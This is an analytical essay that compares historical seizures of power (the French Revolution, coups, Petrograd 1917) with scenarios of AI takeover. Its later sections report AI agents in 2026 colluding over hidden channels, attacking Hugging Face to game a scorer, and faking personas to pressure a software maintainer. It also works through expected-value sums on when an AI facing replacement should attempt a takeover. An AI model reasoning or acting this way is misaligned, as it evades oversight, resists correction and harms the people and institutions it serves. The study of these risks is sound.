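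Kuran measures a society's revolutionary potential as the size of the possible change minus the push needed to start it. Here that is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1. In another of his examples, the society looks equally calm before the push, but people must expect 50% support before the opposition can grow to 80%, so the potential is only 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

Kuran also gives people different weights. A lieutenant stationed in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote village, so a small but influential share of the population can make a revolution. This fits July 1789, when a few thousand French Guards mattered more than most of the army. He thinks the push in France came largely from the government itself, which had become less willing to repress people. He quotes Tocqueville's remark that a bad government is in most danger when it begins to reform.

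A small push can tip a society, but nobody can reliably predict when. Thresholds are invisible, and people who dislike a government have good reason to hide it. In 1991 Kuran applied the same reasoning to Eastern Europe, where the communist governments fell in 1989 to almost everyone's surprise. Revolutionary leaders don't know the thresholds either. Kuran compares them to entrepreneurs who launch a product and discover the demand for it as they go. Someone able to wait for a crisis, as an AI might be, would still have to guess when to act.

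Later work complicates the second lesson a little. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) dropped the assumption that people act exactly when the crowd reaches their threshold. Instead, a person's probability of joining rises as the crowd gets closer to their threshold. At one noise level they used, each person with a threshold of 2 has about a 45% chance of joining a lone rioter in the next round, so a single gap rarely stops the riot. In their simulations, a little individual randomness made the result more predictable, and it could also start a riot in a group with too few people willing to go first. But the researchers could predict the result because they had set the thresholds, which neither Louis XVI nor Robespierre knew.

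The model also suggests how a club can help start a riot. Suppose the nineteen people in the square who had thresholds from 1 to 19 now each wait for twenty others to riot before joining in. If one man throws a stone, nobody joins him. But if he and those nineteen agree in advance to act together, twenty people riot at once and the other eighty follow, even though the group has persuaded nobody outside it.

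The weakness of all these models is that they fit almost any revolution once it has happened. Someone using them can explain a government's fall by saying its support was hollow, or its survival by saying the thresholds were too high. The models explain how a sudden collapse is possible, but they can't show that hidden opposition mattered more than the bankruptcy in 1789.

### From Robespierre to Bonaparte

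The Girondins illustrate how little control the leaders had. They pushed hardest for the war of 1792, expecting it to expose traitors and strengthen their own position, while Robespierre argued against it. The war helped to destroy the monarchy and then the Girondins, and Robespierre benefited from it only for a short time.

In the spring of 1794 the committee executed the radical journalist Jacques Hébert and then the more moderate Georges Danton, and put its own men in charge of the Paris Commune. Kuran argues that some revolutions kill their own supporters because the new rulers have just seen how fast public loyalty can vanish, and they know that some of the people cheering for them are pretending. He lists Robespierre among the victims, but the deputies who killed Robespierre mainly feared that he would kill them.

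On 26 July 1794 Robespierre told the Convention that there were conspirators among its members but refused to name them, so any deputy could imagine he was one of those meant. The next day a few deputies shouted Robespierre down, others joined in, and the Convention ordered his arrest. This looks very much like one of Granovetter's crowds, in which deputies who had voted for whatever the committee wanted discovered in an afternoon how many others hated it.

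The Commune tried to repeat what had worked in 1793 and called out the National Guard. Only about a third of the sections sent men, some 3,000 in all. They stood outside the city hall for hours without clear orders and drifted home during the night. The committee had arrested many of the local leaders who might have rallied them, and the Commune had just announced wage limits that cut many workers' pay. The Convention declared Robespierre an outlaw so that he could be executed without a trial, and he died on 28 July with 21 others.

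His opponents wrote a constitution meant to stop anyone from gaining so much power again. From 1795 five directors shared the executive and two chambers made the laws. As Université Paris 1 notes, the constitution limited terms of office and required rotation. Voters replaced a third of the deputies every year, so each election could produce a majority hostile to the directors. In September 1797 the directors used the army to annul the elections in 49 departments and remove 177 deputies, mostly on the right. In May 1798 they excluded about a hundred newly elected deputies, mostly on the left. By then the generals could see that the government depended on soldiers to overrule voters.

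Emmanuel Sieyès, one of the directors in 1799, had written the most famous pamphlet of 1789 and wanted to replace the constitution with a stronger one. He needed a general for this, but his first choice died in battle in August. Bonaparte, who returned from Egypt in October, was available and very popular.

On 9 November, or 18 Brumaire in the revolutionary calendar, the plotters told the upper chamber that the Jacobins were planning an uprising. The chamber voted to move both chambers to Saint-Cloud, outside Paris, and gave Bonaparte command of the local troops. Three of the five directors resigned and soldiers confined the other two, but almost everything so far had legal cover.

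The plan nearly failed the next day. The deputies had had a night to think, and several thousand soldiers surrounded the palace where they met. Bonaparte made a confused speech to the upper chamber. Then he walked into the lower one, the Council of Five Hundred, with a few grenadiers. Deputies grabbed at him and shouted that he should be declared an outlaw, as Robespierre had been, and his men had to pull him out.

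His brother Lucien, who happened to be president of the Five Hundred, saved him. Lucien refused to put the outlawry to a vote, then went outside and told the soldiers, some of whom were there to guard the deputies, that men with daggers were terrorising the chamber. The troops cleared the hall. That evening a few dozen deputies, rounded up from the grounds and nearby inns, voted to hand the government to three consuls: Bonaparte, Sieyès and another director.

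Sieyès had expected to use Bonaparte, much as Papen later expected to use Hitler. Within about six weeks, a new constitution made Bonaparte First Consul and gave him almost all the power. The official vote to approve it was about 3 million to 1,562, but the historian Claude Langlois later found that officials had roughly doubled the number in favour. When the Bastille fell in July 1789, Bonaparte was a nineteen-year-old artillery lieutenant in a provincial garrison. Nobody who started the Revolution was trying to put him in charge, and he could not have planned for it.

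### Cohesion or numbers

The royal army was far larger than the Paris crowd, but most of it was elsewhere or unwilling to fight, so the revolutionaries could outnumber their opponents where the fighting took place. At the Bastille, about a thousand Parisians faced a garrison of about a hundred. On 10 August 1792 the attackers outnumbered the Swiss Guards by about twenty to one. The organisation of the sections produced that majority by bringing armed men to one place on one morning while the other side's men stood aside. In online debates about AI, some people credit the revolutionaries' success to cohesion and say they had at best as many people as their opponents, while others cite the Bastille as a case of superior numbers. Both are right, because the first group is counting each side's total forces and the second is counting only the people at the fight.

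Historians who study the crowds would dispute that all this was the work of a minority. George Rudé used police records to identify people who took part in the Paris risings and found mostly craftsmen, shopkeepers and wage-earners with their own grievances, whom nobody had hired or duped. The anarchist Peter Kropotkin, in *The Convention -- The Commune -- The Jacobins*, objected to treating the Convention as the ideal revolutionary assembly and pointed out that its two-stage election favoured the wealthy. His history gives much more credit to the Paris sections. On this view, the Jacobin leaders often followed a movement they had not created. That seems right for August 1792, when the section militants moved before most of the leading deputies. It doesn't explain who governed afterwards, since the militants could force the Convention to act but never managed to replace it.

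The peasants are harder for the cohesion theory to explain. In the summer of 1789 they attacked manor houses across much of France and burned the records of what they owed. Georges Lefebvre, who wrote the classic study of that July's rural panic, thought the peasants were making their own revolution, with aims that differed from those of the middle class. On 4 August the frightened Assembly announced the end of feudal privileges, but it expected peasants to buy their way out of most of the payments. Many refused to pay, and in July 1793 the Convention cancelled the remaining payments without compensation. No club or committee organised the peasants, but millions of them wanted the same thing, and no government had enough officials to make them pay.

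Historians have also disagreed about how far the war explains the Terror. Alphonse Aulard saw the Terror largely as a response to invasion and revolt, which would mean the committee owed its power more to the emergency than to the Jacobins' skill. François Furet replied that the ideas behind the Terror were already there in 1789, and that executions in Paris peaked in June and July 1794, when French armies were winning. The timing of the executions is a real problem for Aulard's explanation of the killing, but less of one for the claim that twelve men could not have gained such powers in peacetime. Robespierre's fall a month after a major French victory is consistent with that claim.

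Organisation was not enough to keep control outside Paris. In March 1793 the Convention's order to raise 300,000 soldiers set off a revolt in the Vendée, a rural region in the west where the Jacobins had few friends. The government used tens of thousands of troops to defeat the main rebel army that December. Guerrilla fighting went on until 1796, and the war killed perhaps 200,000 people.

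## Coups: how few people can take a capital, and how often they succeed

Bonaparte seized power in 1799 in a coup, in which people inside the state illegally removed its rulers. Coups provide the most evidence about small groups taking over states. There have been hundreds since 1950, and researchers have counted the failures as well as the successes, which nobody has done properly for conquistadors or revolutionary clubs.

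*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, by the political scientists Powell and Thyne (2011), provides the most widely used count. It includes only open, illegal attempts by soldiers or other members of the state's elite to remove the chief executive, whether or not anyone dies. A coup succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the Soviet officials who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in August 1991 failed.

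### Turning part of the state against the rest

In *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* (1968), the military strategist Edward Luttwak describes how plotters win over a small but critical part of the state and use it to cut the government off from everything else it controls. A country with 50,000 soldiers may have only a few thousand close enough to the capital to matter in the first hours. The plotters need a few of these nearby units to act and the others to stay in their barracks, and they can ignore the rest of the army.

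Luttwak thought coups worked best in poor countries where few people took part in politics, because most of the public would accept new rulers. In his view, a coup also required a state with one real centre of power. If regional governments or large companies could operate without the capital, the plotters might capture the ministries but control very little.

He explains why a coup can be so small compared with the state it captures, but he says less about the nearby units the plotters have not recruited. Their officers wake up to gunfire and must decide within hours which side to support.

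### Making success look certain

In *Seizing Power* (2017), the political scientist Naunihal Singh focuses on that decision. According to Lawfare, he compares three views of a coup. If a coup is a battle, the stronger side wins. If it is an election, each officer backs the side he prefers. Singh favours the third view, that a coup is a coordination game in which each officer mainly wants to be on the same side as everyone else. Few officers want to fight their colleagues, and those on the losing side may go to prison or be shot.

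Some invented numbers show how far this can outweigh an officer's preferences. Suppose that ending up on the losing side would cost him 100 points, and that helping the plotters would cost him another 5 because he slightly prefers the government. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability p, backing the government costs him 100p on average, and backing the coup costs 100(1 − p) + 5. He does better to join the plotters once

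100p > 100(1 − p) + 5, or p > 0.525.

An officer who dislikes the plotters much more, at 40 points instead of 5, joins once he thinks their chance of success is above 70%. If the plotters can convince both officers that the chance is 75%, both will join, although neither wants the plotters to win.

The plotters' main job is therefore to make officers believe that the coup has already succeeded. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, gave an example on episode 46 of Daniel Filan's podcast (2025). Someone with a tenth of the army storms the main buildings, intimidates the key commanders into silence, and announces on the radio that the army is behind him. Most of the other soldiers may support the government, but they can't safely ask one another which side they are on, and nobody contradicts the announcement. This resembles the threshold model of riots, except that the plotters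 try to change everyone's expectations at once.

Singh drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and his own dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. He found a strong correlation between success and the plotters' ability to appear in control. The correlation alone can't prove his theory, because plotters with more support will also find it easier to capture a radio station. The interviews help because they show what officers were thinking when they chose a side. Mitchell Sutton, who reviewed the book for Australian Outlook, praised both the data and the case studies, which come mainly from Ghana.

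Singh also found that coups from the top of the military succeed most often and coups from the bottom least often. Generals can call a meeting of senior commanders and tell them that everyone present has agreed to the coup. As Davidson describes it, this may be enough if nobody speaks up, because each commander takes the others' silence for consent. Colonels and majors command troops but can't summon the generals, so they usually have to capture something visible and broadcast from it. Ordinary soldiers have no authority over other units and must first defy their own officers, which gives the government an early warning.

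Soldiers from the lower ranks attempted coups in Ghana in 1967 and 1979, and the second succeeded. In April 1967 Lieutenant Samuel Arthur drove into Accra with about 120 men and captured the radio station. His men killed one of the ruling generals, but senior officers rallied and arrested Arthur the same day. In June 1979 soldiers freed Jerry Rawlings, a flight lieutenant who was on trial for an earlier mutiny, and put him on the radio. The government fell after a day of fighting.

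A coup in Spain failed even though the plotters captured almost everyone who ran the country. On 23 February 1981, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero and about 200 Civil Guards seized the parliament with the cabinet inside. A general in Valencia put tanks on the streets and waited for other commanders to join him. King Juan Carlos spent the evening telephoning those commanders. Soon after one in the morning, he appeared on television in uniform to say that he had ordered the military to uphold the constitution, and the plotters surrendered later that day. On Singh's view, the king had made the coup look likely to fail. Many officers were also personally loyal to him, so the case doesn't show whether their loyalty or the expectation of failure mattered more.

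Niger is a closer comparison. In July 2023 General Abdourahamane Tchiani, the commander of the presidential guard, detained the president. Officers from several services appeared together on television that night. The next day the army command backed them, saying it wanted to avoid a deadly clash between the forces.

On the night of 28 August 2026, other soldiers tried to remove Tchiani. According to allAfrica's *Emmanuel Macron sous le feu des accusations de l'aes* (2026), they tried to take the presidential palace, the airport and state television, which stopped broadcasting for a little over an hour. State media, quoted in The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026), put their number in the hundreds. Deutschlandfunk's *Angriffe im Niger* (2026) reports that they also took officers hostage at an air base, which suggests that the attempt came from the lower ranks.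 Taking a television station off the air helps a coup much less than broadcasting from it, because soldiers elsewhere learn nothing about who is winning.

The presidential guard retook the base by early evening with help from Africa Corps, a Russian paramilitary force headquartered there. The Russians did not have to live with Niger's officers afterwards, so they had less reason to wait to see whom those officers would support. Governments that can call on foreign troops are harder to overthrow by the method Singh describes.

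### Petrograd, October 1917

After the tsar fell in early 1917, a Provisional Government took over Russia, but many soldiers in Petrograd, the capital, followed the Petrograd Soviet, a council elected by workers and soldiers. The Soviet had told them to ignore any government order that conflicted with its own. In September the Bolsheviks, the radical socialist party led by Vladimir Lenin, won control of the Soviet, and Leon Trotsky became its chairman. Dates here follow the calendar Russia then used, 13 days behind the modern one.

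In early October the government proposed to send much of the garrison to the front, where few of the soldiers wanted to go. The Soviet created a Military Revolutionary Committee, officially to defend the city against the Germans and counter-revolutionaries, and the Bolsheviks ran their uprising from it. The committee sent representatives to the regiments. On 22 October it told the garrison to obey only orders the committee had signed, and most units complied. In Luttwak's terms, the Bolsheviks controlled the critical part of the state before anyone attacked a building.

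Everyone knew a rising was likely. Two leading Bolsheviks opposed it, and one had said so in a newspaper on 18 October. The prime minister, Alexander Kerensky, thought he could crush it. On 24 October he closed two Bolshevik newspapers. The committee's men reopened them and began to occupy bridges and the telegraph office. By the next morning they had also taken railway stations, the state bank and the telephone exchange with almost no shooting, and Kerensky had left by car to look for loyal troops.

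At about ten that morning the committee announced that the Provisional Government had fallen. The ministers were still in the Winter Palace, and the attackers didn't arrest them until about two the next morning. But Lenin wanted the matter to be settled already when a national congress of soviets opened that evening. The announcement came true partly because so few people were willing to fight for the government.

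Trotsky later estimated that at most 25,000 to 30,000 people took an active part, in a city of about two million. The garrison had well over 100,000 soldiers, and most of them stayed in their barracks. Kerensky had been counting on the Cossack regiments, but they refused to come out. The palace's defenders were mainly officer cadets, with some Cossacks and a company of women soldiers, and many of them left during the day. Only a few people died.

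The Bolsheviks took the telephone exchange easily because the garrison had already stopped obeying the government. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* gets this order of events wrong when it uses the case to argue that a small, disciplined group can defeat a larger, divided elite once it holds the main points of communication. The Bolsheviks were not a very small group either, since the party had at least 200,000 members by October. Its promise to end the war was popular with soldiers who were about to be sent to the front.

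Holding on to power was much harder. In Moscow the Bolsheviks had to fight for about a week, and hundreds of people died. In November they let the planned election for a Constituent Assembly go ahead and won about 24% of the vote. The Socialist Revolutionaries, whose support was mainly among peasants, won about 40%. The Bolsheviks did much better in Petrograd, in Moscow and among soldiers near the capital, where support had mattered in October. The Assembly met on 5 January 1918. Before dawn the next morning, the guard commander told its chairman that his men were tired, and when the deputies returned later that day, soldiers kept them out.

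The Bolsheviks then fought a civil war until the early 1920s. Their army grew to about five million men, and millions died, mostly from disease and hunger. Their opponents still had a real chance of reversing the coup in 1919, so the takeover was not complete until several years after Lenin's government took office. Some 30,000 people took the capital, but keeping the country required an army more than a hundred times as large.

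### How often coups succeed

Powell and Thyne merged 14 earlier lists, which gave them 2,141 possible coups, and discarded more than 800 that they could not confirm or that did not fit their definition. They ended up with 457 attempts in 94 countries between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded and 230 failed.

| Region | Attempts, 1950–2010 | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 169 | 51.5% |
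| Americas | 145 | 48.3% |
| Middle East | 72 | 45.8% |
| Asia | 59 | 55.9% |
| Europe | 12 | 33.3% |

Coups were most common in the mid-1960s, with 12 successes each in 1963 and 1966, and then became rarer. From 2003 to 2010, 12 of 18 attempts succeeded. This is weak evidence that plotters had become more skilful, because 18 tosses of a fair coin give at least 12 heads about 12% of the time.

Powell and Thyne have kept adding cases to their data, which by the early 2020s included about 490 coup attempts, still split almost evenly between success and failure. Between August 2020 and August 2023, soldiers took power eight times in Africa, twice each in Mali and Burkina Faso and once each in Guinea, Sudan, Niger and Gabon. Other attempts failed. In December 2025, a group in Benin announced its victory on state television but was defeated within hours. Powell and Thyne tentatively added the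 August 2026 attempt in Niger and said substantial revisions to the data would follow.

About half of coup attempts succeed, which is far more than most people would guess when a few hundred conspirators take on a state. But attempts are rare. Countries average about one every 25 years, and a few countries account for many of them, including Bolivia, which has had more than 20. Mature democracies have had hardly any, so the average is of little use for estimating the chances of a coup in the United States or Britain.

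The rate also covers only plotters who acted openly. Many conspiracies end when someone reveals the plot, or when the plotters find they have too few supporters and give up. Powell and Thyne leave these out because they are hard to verify and governments sometimes invent plots as an excuse for arrests. In October 2000, for instance, Haiti arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot, and nobody can tell whether they would have acted.

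The events they discarded included 167 in which nobody had openly tried to take power. If all 167 were real plots that failed, counting them would lower the success rate from 50% to 227/(457 + 167), or 36%. The true rate per plot is probably lower still, since a plot that its members quietly abandon may leave no record. The Cline Center, a research centre at the University of Illinois, includes thwarted conspiracies in its own dataset, but only those that somebody discovered.

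Powell and Thyne's definition also limits the count to plots by insiders. They excluded 153 events as rebel or insurgent fighting and 18 more as the work of foreign governments or mercenaries. A colonel who joins a plot already has weapons, access to the base, and subordinates who are used to obeying him, so his odds of success are a poor guide to the odds for a group with none of these.

Small groups of outsiders have occasionally seized power. In 1978 the French mercenary Bob Denard took the Comoros, a very poor island state of about 300,000 people, with around 50 men. Three years later Mike Hoare tried to take the Seychelles with a similar number of men, who posed as members of a beer-drinking club. The attempt failed after a customs officer found a gun in one of their bags at the airport, and most of the group escaped on a hijacked airliner.

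### Coups without soldiers

*AI-Enabled Coups*, which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought in April 2025, starts from the fact that seizing power has always required many people's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can refuse to work. Davidson gave Filan the example of a military government in Ghana that returned power to civilians because so much of society would not cooperate with it. If AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, a ruler would no longer need their cooperation.

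Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Davidson thinks it might be legal under current US law to program military robots simply to follow the president's instructions. Someone could also hide a loyalty inside a system that appears to serve the state. An engineer or executive at an AI company might do this before the government bought the system, and the loyalty could spread to later systems it helped to build. Finally, a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to out-plan everyone else.

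They also propose safeguards:

- Developers would train their systems to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order.
- Independent experts would test AI systems for hidden loyalties, and companies would secure them against tampering.
- Companies would share their strongest capabilities with several branches of government and other institutions, so that no small group had them alone.
- Armies would buy AI from more than one developer and would not let one person control all of it.

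In Singh's theory, plotters win because officers are afraid of backing the losing side. A robot that follows fixed rules would not have that fear, and a false radio announcement would not win it over. Well-designed military AI could make an ordinary coup harder, but that would depend on who wrote the rules and whether anyone had secretly changed them.

Telling military AI to stay out of politics would not be enough to prevent a coup. Davidson thinks that if 10% of a country's military AI secretly obeyed one person and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis, the 10% would win. In October 1917, most of the Petrograd garrison did nothing while a much smaller force took the city. To prevent this, the other 90% would need instructions to resist an illegal seizure of power, and somebody would have to decide in advance how the AI should recognise one.

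That is difficult when the person seizing power is also changing the law. Davidson considers mature democracies fairly safe from military coups and worries more about "executive coups", in which an elected leader removes the limits on his own power one at a time, as happened in Venezuela. Hitler went from chancellor to dictator in a similar way, and AI systems loyal to the law might have obeyed him after the Enabling Act. Powell and Thyne removed 52 such cases from their list, so their success rate does not apply to the danger Davidson thinks is greatest in a democracy.

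The argument as a whole depends most heavily on machines that can replace soldiers and officials in large numbers, and no army is close to that yet. Davidson replies that a leader could use AI much earlier to plan moves against opponents, but the leader would then still need people to carry them out. The opponents would probably have capable AI too, unless someone had denied them access. Sharing the strongest systems more widely would make it harder to deny access, but it would also give more people the chance to misuse them, for instance in cyberattacks. We also can't tell from history how likely any of this is, because every coup so far has depended on human soldiers.

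### If the AI acts for itself

*AI-Enabled Coups* is mainly about people using AI to take power. An AI acting for itself would not need an ambitious general or executive to start the plot, so watching such people would not reveal it. No one would have to plant a hidden loyalty either, since an AI might acquire its own aims by accident during training. Tests for hidden loyalties might catch accidental aims as well as planted loyalties, but an auditor looking for a human beneficiary could miss an AI that was acting for itself.

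Buying AI from several developers would still help, unless the systems cooperated with each other. But training an AI to refuse illegal orders offers little protection if the training has failed, and an AI seizing power for itself would be strong evidence of that failure.

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson leans towards thinking that a human takeover would be worse. A person willing to seize a whole country is likely to be unusually selfish or vengeful, whereas a power-hungry AI might still have some of the decent values its makers tried to give it. He is unsure, partly because future systems may be trained much more on completing tasks and less on behaving well. Such systems might use the world for something that people would consider worthless.

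The two dangers could also occur together. Someone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with the weapons and the ministries, and would have replaced the people who could have helped take them back. Something similar happened on a small scale in the Comoros. After capturing the country, Denard restored its ousted president, Ahmed Abdallah, who then depended for eleven years on a presidential guard run by Denard's mercenaries. Abdallah was shot dead in his palace in November 1989, with Denard in the room, shortly after agreeing to get rid of them.

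## What an AI would bring to a seizure of power, and what it would lack

Denard had guns, about 50 men and a former president to put back in office. An AI would start with none of these, but it would have some advantages that no mercenary or conquistador had.

| Need | How earlier groups met it | What an AI would have | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Cortés recruited allies, and Hitler built a mass party | Copies of itself, and conversations with millions of users | Followers who can act in the physical world |
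| Money | Pizarro took a ransom, and the East India Company took Bengal's taxes | Work it could sell online | A legal right to own anything |
| Information | The Totonacs told Cortés who the Aztecs' enemies were | The ability to read enormous amounts of text quickly | Knowledge that nobody has written down |
| Coordination | The Jacobin clubs exchanged letters and instructions | Copies with the same training that can exchange messages in seconds | Private channels, unless it hid them from its owners |
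| Trust | Clive offered Mir Jafar a throne and had troops to back the offer | Perhaps a long record of good advice | Any way to guarantee a promise |
| Physical force | Soldiers, cavalry and storm troopers | Whatever weapons people connect to it | A body |

An AI could fill some of these gaps by hiring people, who can own property and carry weapons. Trust would be harder to get, because anyone who helped an AI to power would have to believe that it would keep its promises once it no longer needed them, and no court could make it do so. Tlaxcala took the same risk with Cortés because it was losing a war, and a losing politician or a failing company might take it with an AI.

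### Advisers, proxies and copies

By the end of Kokotajlo's imagined war, the winning side's AI advisers use the people who obey them to put down the people who don't. He doesn't explain how they get from giving advice to giving orders, but something similar has happened among humans. In the seventh and early eighth centuries, the Frankish kings left more and more of their government to an official called the mayor of the palace, who led the army and handed out land. By 751 the nobles were so used to following the mayor, Pippin, that he deposed the king and took the crown himself. A president who tried to overrule an AI adviser might likewise find that his generals, after years of following its recommendations, saw no reason to stop. But Pippin's family had its own estates and armed followers, whereas an AI adviser would run on somebody else's computers, and the president would need only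 a few loyal technicians to switch it off.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* calls the ambitious people an AI might back "a portfolio of human proxies". The essay says a superintelligent AI would probably find faster methods than helping such people to power, but offers this method as proof that a takeover is possible. Twentieth-century dictators could order almost anything built, and Stalin ordered an atomic bomb. A proxy with that much power could order the factories and robots that would let the AI do without people, whom the essay calls its "biological bootloader".

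Germany tried a strategy like this against its enemies in the First World War. It sent rifles to Irish republicans and money to Indian nationalists, but the British intercepted the rifles and broke up the Indian plots. In April 1917 it let Lenin cross its territory on his way home from Switzerland, hoping that he would weaken Russia. By March 1918 he had taken power and made peace. This one success made up for the failures, which fits the essay's argument. But Lenin accepted Germany's terms only after its army had resumed its advance, and he repudiated the treaty in November, two days after Germany lost the war. A proxy who has won power has his own aims and may no longer need his sponsor. Germany could use its army to hold Lenin to the bargain for a while, but an AI probably wouldn't have an army.

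A commenter under the essay imagined a smaller-scale scenario in which five or so capable people who would not normally work together might do so because they all trusted the same likeable AI. The AI would only have to be a focal point for people unhappy with how things were, not a mastermind. But the commenter had noticed that young engineers, whom such a group would badly need, seemed less likely than other people to become attached to a chatbot.

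Karnofsky's argument relies on the number of AIs, and works even if each one is no cleverer than a person. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. He supposes that around 2036 a company trains the first AI that can do any job a person could do remotely. By his estimate, the computers that trained it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over a hundred times as many as the US military's active and reserve personnel, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more computers until there were billions of copies. They would also need somewhere to run where their owners could not shut them down. Human allies could buy or rent such a place in their own names.

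The conquistadors offer little support for this argument, because Karnofsky accepts that AIs might have to match the strength of the rest of the world combined, and explains how they could. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the copies work together against people. Their owners would presumably expect some useful work from several hundred million copies. Karnofsky suggests that the copies could fake this work, but they would have to do so on an enormous scale.

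### What AI agents did in July 2026

In July 2026 a large number of AI agents (AI models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) worked together against their owner's wishes. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them to test their hacking skills, and meant each to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

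The investigators came from two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, and spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI did not pay them, but it could remove non-public information from their report. They wrote that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted a removal.

The agents organised themselves quickly. One became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that started with this coordinator. The agents also made rules about who was in charge of what, though these sometimes broke down into conflict. On 11 July, when the attack took off, over 90% of the 533 agents active on their message board quickly joined in. According to a passage of the report quoted in an online discussion, one agent judged the attack malicious and refused to take part.

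In Singh's account of coups, officers hold back because they fear ending up on the losing side. Some of these agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that the others could learn something. A conspiracy of such agents would not have to convince each member that it was winning. But the volunteers may have had little to lose, because the recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets and pressed some that already seemed to have spoiled their chances.

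The agents were trying to pass their tasks, not to gain power. OpenAI had given many of them impossible tasks by mistake. They already had a way to produce the right answers, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out more about the scorer. Hundreds of agents worked together for days to get around a check that did not exist. They could share information very quickly, but that didn't correct the false belief. By the morning of 12 July, the runs of all the main coordinators had ended and the attack had found little of use. It soon died down.

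Cotra (2026) wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within another six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. The group could recruit each new model the company built and weaken the monitoring. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the group could gain control of the company, and by then governments and armies might depend on the company's systems.

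This resembles Pizarro's capture of the Inca chain of command, since the agents would take over a working organisation while its staff kept running it. Cotra's 50% is a judgment about how agents behave, including how many cooperate, how ambitious they are and how much they deceive. The incident is good evidence about that behaviour, but it offers almost none about the later steps, in which generals and ministers would have to depend on the company so completely that they could not stop.

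The agents at OpenAI dealt mostly with computers and one another, but in a test later that month at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent tried to manipulate a person. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In ten of them, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake people to pressure the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the problem and has found no evidence of real-world harm.

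The agent was trying to use the maintainer as an unwitting proxy. Unlike the paid volunteers in the persuasion experiments, maintainers have good reason to distrust code from strangers, and a single refusal stopped this attempt. One failure doesn't show how often such attempts would fail, and AISI thinks that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome. The conditions were also unusual. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible. AISI can't yet say whether the agent thought the people were real. AISI declined an interview with Scientific American, so most of what outsiders know comes from its own account, though it plans an independent review with METR.

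Neither group of agents had to do anything like governing, or even keep a human follower for a week. Breaking into a company or fooling a stranger can be over in hours. Pizarro and Lenin had their worst troubles after that stage, when they had to keep armed people fed, paid and obedient for years.

### A hundred attempts

The maintainer's refusal would matter less if an agent could try the same thing on a hundred other people. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* makes this point in reply to the objection that dictators were mostly lucky. Lenin failed for years before a war gave him an opportunity, and an AI could also wait.

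Suppose an AI backs 100 people, each with an independent 2% chance of gaining power. The chance that all of them fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87%.

But a failure could also give the whole effort away. Suppose that each failure carries a 5% risk of doing so, and that exposure puts an end to everything. Each attempt then has a 2% chance of success, a 4.9% chance of exposure (0.98 × 0.05), and otherwise fails without anyone noticing. The chance of success before exposure is about

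0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.049) = 29%.

More attempts would hardly help, because after 50 there is already a 97% chance that the AI has either succeeded or been caught. Better secrecy would help a lot. If each failure carried only a 1% risk of exposure, the AI's chance of succeeding within 100 attempts would be 64%.

The attempts might also succeed or fail together. Suppose that half the time the world is calm and nobody can seize power, and half the time it is in crisis and each attempt has a 4% chance. The average chance per attempt is still 2%, but the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts falls from 87% to 49%, even with no risk of exposure. These figures are all invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show that the objection that a takeover would need luck is weaker for an AI that can fail in private than for one whose failures put people on guard.

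An AI that estimated its chances of success at 29% would still have to decide whether to try. Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, argues that the classic case for AI risk assumes an AI that could take over easily, in many ways, and almost without risk. Such an AI has little reason not to try. One that might fail has to weigh its chance of success, how much it would gain, how strongly it objects to what it would have to do along the way, how bad failure would be, and how well it could do without a takeover.

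Suppose that success is worth 100 points to an AI, after subtracting for anything it dislikes doing to get there. Failure is worth 0, and carrying on peacefully is worth 50. The AI should try only if its chance of success is above 50%. If failure is worth −20, perhaps because its developers would retrain it, the chance has to be above 58%. But if carrying on peacefully is worth only 10 and failure is again worth 0, any chance above 10% is enough, so a 29% chance would justify trying. Cortés was in roughly that position. After his mutiny he faced arrest if he went home empty-handed, so he had less to lose than a contented landowner. An AI that expected its developer to replace it within months might reason the same way.

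Carlsmith draws some hope from this, because when an AI has only a few routes to power and they all involve lying or hacking, even fairly crude training against lying and hacking might be enough to deter it. The Hugging Face attack is discouraging on this point, since Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined in anyway. But they were risking much less than an AI attempting a takeover would, so they may not have needed much reason to join.

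### Does intelligence bring power?

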